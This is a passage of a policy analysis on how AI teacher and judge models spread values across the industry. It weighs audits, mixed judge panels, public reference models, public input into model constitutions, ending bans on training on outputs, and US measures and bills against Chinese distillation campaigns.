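An auditor could check a developer's claims by inspecting its training records, testing the finished model for traces of a teacher model, or both. This would shift some power from developers to auditors and whoever appoints them.

Tests on text alone can identify a teacher among fairly distinct candidates, but they are less reliable when the candidates are closely related or the model has since been trained on a newer teacher. Even a good test would flag some models that have no hidden teacher. Suppose an auditor screens 200 models, of which 20 have a hidden teacher, with a test that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 models correctly and 9 wrongly, so more than a third of the flags will be false. A positive result is therefore better used to request training records than to justify punishment.

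Records are better evidence, but developers regard them as trade secrets, so an audit would need confidential access and staff who understand training. The audit would also work only if the developer had kept the records and knew the history of any public dataset it used.

No general system of this kind exists yet. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in its summary correctly and demand corrections, but its role does not include checking whether the provider trained on particular content. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has broader powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission could presumably use these powers to investigate a model's origins.

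American interest in the subject is mostly about China. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business, with documents from companies including Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees found that the models were already widely used but hard to track, since anyone can download, adapt and rename them. One group of their recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

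In their foreword, the chairmen come close to arguing that choosing a reference model is a form of power. They write that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". They apply this only to developers who answer to Beijing, but it is just as true of a model trained in California.

### Requiring several judges and a human check

A standard could require developers and benchmark authors to use judge models from several unrelated families and to have people review a sample of the results. This would shift some influence from the makers of popular judges to whoever wrote the standard, because they would decide which families count as unrelated.

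The evidence for mixed panels is only moderately encouraging. They reduce self-preference without removing it, and most of the benefit comes from using accurate judges. If three judges' errors were correlated at 0.59, as in the experiment with small models on estimation problems, the panel would be equivalent to about $3/(1+2\times0.59)$, or 1.4, independent judges. A developer could therefore comply fully with a rule requiring judges from three model families and gain very little. A better standard would require evidence that the judges make different mistakes, regardless of who built them.

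Human review is more useful because people are less likely to share the judges' blind spots, and a small sample goes a long way. If a share $f$ of a student's answers have some flaw, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

For a flaw in 2% of answers, 150 answers are enough for a 95% chance. For a flaw in 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

Lambert puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more, so the first check would cost at least about $150 and the second at least about $3,000. Having people grade a million answers would cost at least a million dollars, whereas three language-model judges could do it for less than $30,000. It therefore makes sense to use language models for most of the grading and people for a sample.

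Reviewers still have to recognise a flaw. They may not notice a slight political slant in one answer unless they compare many answers. They also bring their own opinions, and someone has to choose the reviewers.

As of December 2026, no government is known to require such panels. The EU's form requires developers to name any judge they use in training, but they can rely on a single judge, and they don't have to name judges used only for benchmarks.

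### Publicly funded reference models

Governments or non-profits could build reference models and publish everything about them, including the values they were meant to have. The Swiss AI Initiative has done part of this with its 8- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the Apertus training summary the highest marks in their study and recommend it as an example for other providers.

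Such a project would give developers another teacher model and reduce their dependence on a few companies, but it would also give power to whoever controls it. This might be a problem in the United States, where the White House wants models to be "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". In The Decoder's view, the Trump administration uses neutrality as a label for its own political messages. A publicly funded model would need some protection from the government that paid for it, perhaps like the protection a public broadcaster or central bank has.

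The main doubt is whether developers would use a publicly funded teacher model. They mostly choose teachers for ability, and none of the published recipes discussed earlier used Apertus. The House committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. If large American companies haven't managed this, a public agency with a smaller budget may not either. The agency would also have to keep paying for new versions, because a teacher becomes outdated within a year or two.

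A public judge model might have better prospects than a public teacher model, and it would require far less computing power. AlpacaEval spread GPT-4's preferences widely because GPT-4 was its default judge, and a public body could similarly attach an open judge to a benchmark that many developers want to do well on. If this succeeded, however, a single judge would again influence most of the industry, this time with a public mandate.

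As of December 2026, some open models have public or charitable funding, but none is a standard teacher or judge. The House committees want to "Build the American Alternative" to Chinese open-weight models, and the White House also supports open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Both are mainly concerned with American competitiveness, which private companies could provide without giving the public any say in the models' values.

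### Public input into the documents that state a model's values

Labs could also let the public help write the documents that describe how a model should behave. The best-known trial is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. A broadly representative group of 1,094 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

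Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and there were two in this case. The researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. The measure for this, group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{a_g+1}{n_g+2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement and $a_g$ is the number who agreed. (The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score.)

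If a population is split into groups of 800 and 200 people, a statement supported by 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one has 84% support overall, but a consensus score of only about 0.38. A statement with 80% support in both groups has less overall support but a higher score, about 0.64. The method therefore protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also tends to leave out questions on which the groups disagree, and a model still has to respond to those questions.

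The researchers merged similar statements, rewrote them as principles that a judge model could apply, and trained a small model on them. The public constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's own on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's text, but the two models' political opinions were similar. Changing the constitution may affect a model's political opinions less than one would expect, perhaps because they were already largely set in the starting model.

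A more recent exercise was more limited. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the equivalent of Anthropic's constitution. The preferences mostly matched the spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

Public input costs little compared with training a leading model. It could have a large effect when the model is a popular teacher, because it would also affect people who use the teacher's students. But the lab still decides whom to consult, what to ask and whether to act on the result. If Americans write the principles for a teacher that developers use worldwide, most of the people affected will have had no part in writing them. As of December 2026, public input is voluntary, and no major lab is known to have agreed to be bound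 by it.

### Ending the bans on training

Competition policy could weaken labs' control over who trains on their models' outputs. A legislature or court could declare clauses against training competing models unenforceable against customers who pay and identify themselves honestly. A stronger policy would require the largest labs to license their models' outputs on fair terms for use in training.

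The weaker version might achieve more than expected, because the price of the outputs is often not the main obstacle. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would cost $300,000, which a well-funded startup could afford. But a lab that lost its ban could respond by withholding its best model from the public, hiding more of its reasoning or charging more. To prevent this, regulators would have to set prices and conditions for products that change every few months.

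Developers who now respect the terms would gain the most. The labs would lose control over who copies them but might gain influence over how other models behave. Suppose four permitted teachers each have a quarter of all students. A standard measure of concentration, the effective number of teachers, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so here it is 4. If a lab then opens up a better model and 80% of students switch to it, leaving 5% with each of the other four, the sum of squares is $0.64+0.01=0.65$ and the effective number falls to about 1.5. Developers have five teachers to choose from instead of four, but the models they build will be much more alike.

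Meta's decision in 2024 to let people train other models on Llama's outputs shows that a large company can operate without banning the practice. It is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their models. The economic objection to lifting such bans is that labs will invest less if rivals can copy the results cheaply. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, thinks foreign companies can stay 6 to 12 months behind American ones for 5 to 10% of the cost. If he is right, domestic rivals could do the same.

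A licence could address another objection, that students lose their teacher's safeguards. A lab might permit training only if the student also learns from examples of refusals and its developer names the teacher. The drawback is that this would give the lab more say over the student's values.

American legislation is moving in the opposite direction. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 describes training that follows the model owner's terms as legitimate and "fundamentally distinct" from an extraction attack. It would protect authorised distillation but leave the labs to decide what is authorised.

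### Measures against copying

On 23 April 2026 the White House's science and technology office published a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The office promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. It also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls the measures reasonable but compares them with twenty years of ineffective responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He would prefer tighter controls on chip exports.

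Labs have their own reason to cooperate, because a network of fake accounts that one lab bans can move to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, fear of antitrust law has limited this sharing, and the government could remove the legal uncertainty with a short policy statement like the one it issued on cybersecurity in 2014.

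The fear has some basis. If labs share only the technical signs of fraudulent accounts, honest developers lose nothing. But if labs begin to exchange the names of customers they suspect of training on model outputs, a startup that one lab suspects could lose access to all of them. Any exemption from antitrust law should therefore cover only the sharing of information about fraud.

One of two relevant bills in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models and which had supplied the fake accounts. The government would then publish a list of the attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires American companies to get a licence before exporting to anyone on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The bill would cost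 about $35 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), and it could still become part of the annual defence bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

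Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides proposed the other, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for defending models against distillation from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on.

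*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports criticism that the Model Theft Act relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A lab could change who is exposed to federal sanctions by editing its terms. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. With these changes, the bill would still cover the conduct that Anthropic complained about and would leave honest developers alone.

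The US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

### The security case, and what it would cost developers

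Supporters of sanctions argue that technical defences alone can't solve the problem. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that when Anthropic banned fake accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, and that a Chinese lab that gets caught suffers almost no consequences. It proposes starting with the Entity List, then adding limited sanctions on cloud computing and on the people involved, and freezing the labs' assets only if the campaigns continue. Each step would have conditions for lifting it.

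The argument for acting urgently is that copied abilities may reach the Chinese military, or anyone else, without the original safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a recent open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as an American model that five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. Because Zhipu published the weights, anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can remove the safeguards.

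This is a serious danger, but it is less clear that stopping distillation would remove it. The government had put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 because of its links to the military, and Zhipu still produced what NIST considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. (It might have done even better without the restrictions.)

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese AI models' progress comes from copying American ones. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, accepts that this is hard to estimate but argues that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months so consistently that independent innovation is an unlikely explanation. This argument isn't convincing, since published research, chip shortages and leaks could also produce a steady lag. Toner told the Senate that several other factors, including the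 skill of Chinese engineers, are at least as important as distillation.

Sanctions could also leave American developers with fewer teacher models. Freezing a lab's assets would affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If lawyers decided that teachers such as Qwen3 and R1 were too risky, a startup that also respected the American labs' terms would have only gpt-oss and a few others to choose from.

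China might itself cut off the supply of models. The House committees found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Developers could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind newer ones.

### Where the goals conflict

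The measures would affect the number of available teachers and the reach of each teacher in different ways. These are the likely effects:

| Measure | Teachers open to a developer who obeys the rules | Reach of the most popular teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | No change | Little change, but easier to see |
| A public reference model | One more | Smaller, if developers adopt it |
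| Public input into values | No change | No change, but more people help to set the values that spread |
| Ending bans on training | Several more | Probably larger |
| Blocking fraudulent accounts | No change | Smaller in China |
| Sanctions that deter the use of Chinese open-weight models | Fewer | Larger for the remaining open-weight teachers |

Blocking fraudulent accounts harms honest developers less than any other measure against copying, but some defences also affect outsiders who want to study a model. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from modifying a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Safety researchers sometimes edit conversations to see how a model behaves in situations it would rarely reach by itself, so they may need special access.

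People who worry about AI values may also disagree about the policy on China. If the restrictions work, Chinese labs will have to rely more on their own teacher models, and the world's models may become more varied. But Chinese models would then learn less from Claude and GPT about how to treat a user who is ill, frightened or asking for advice, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks American models handle those conversations well.
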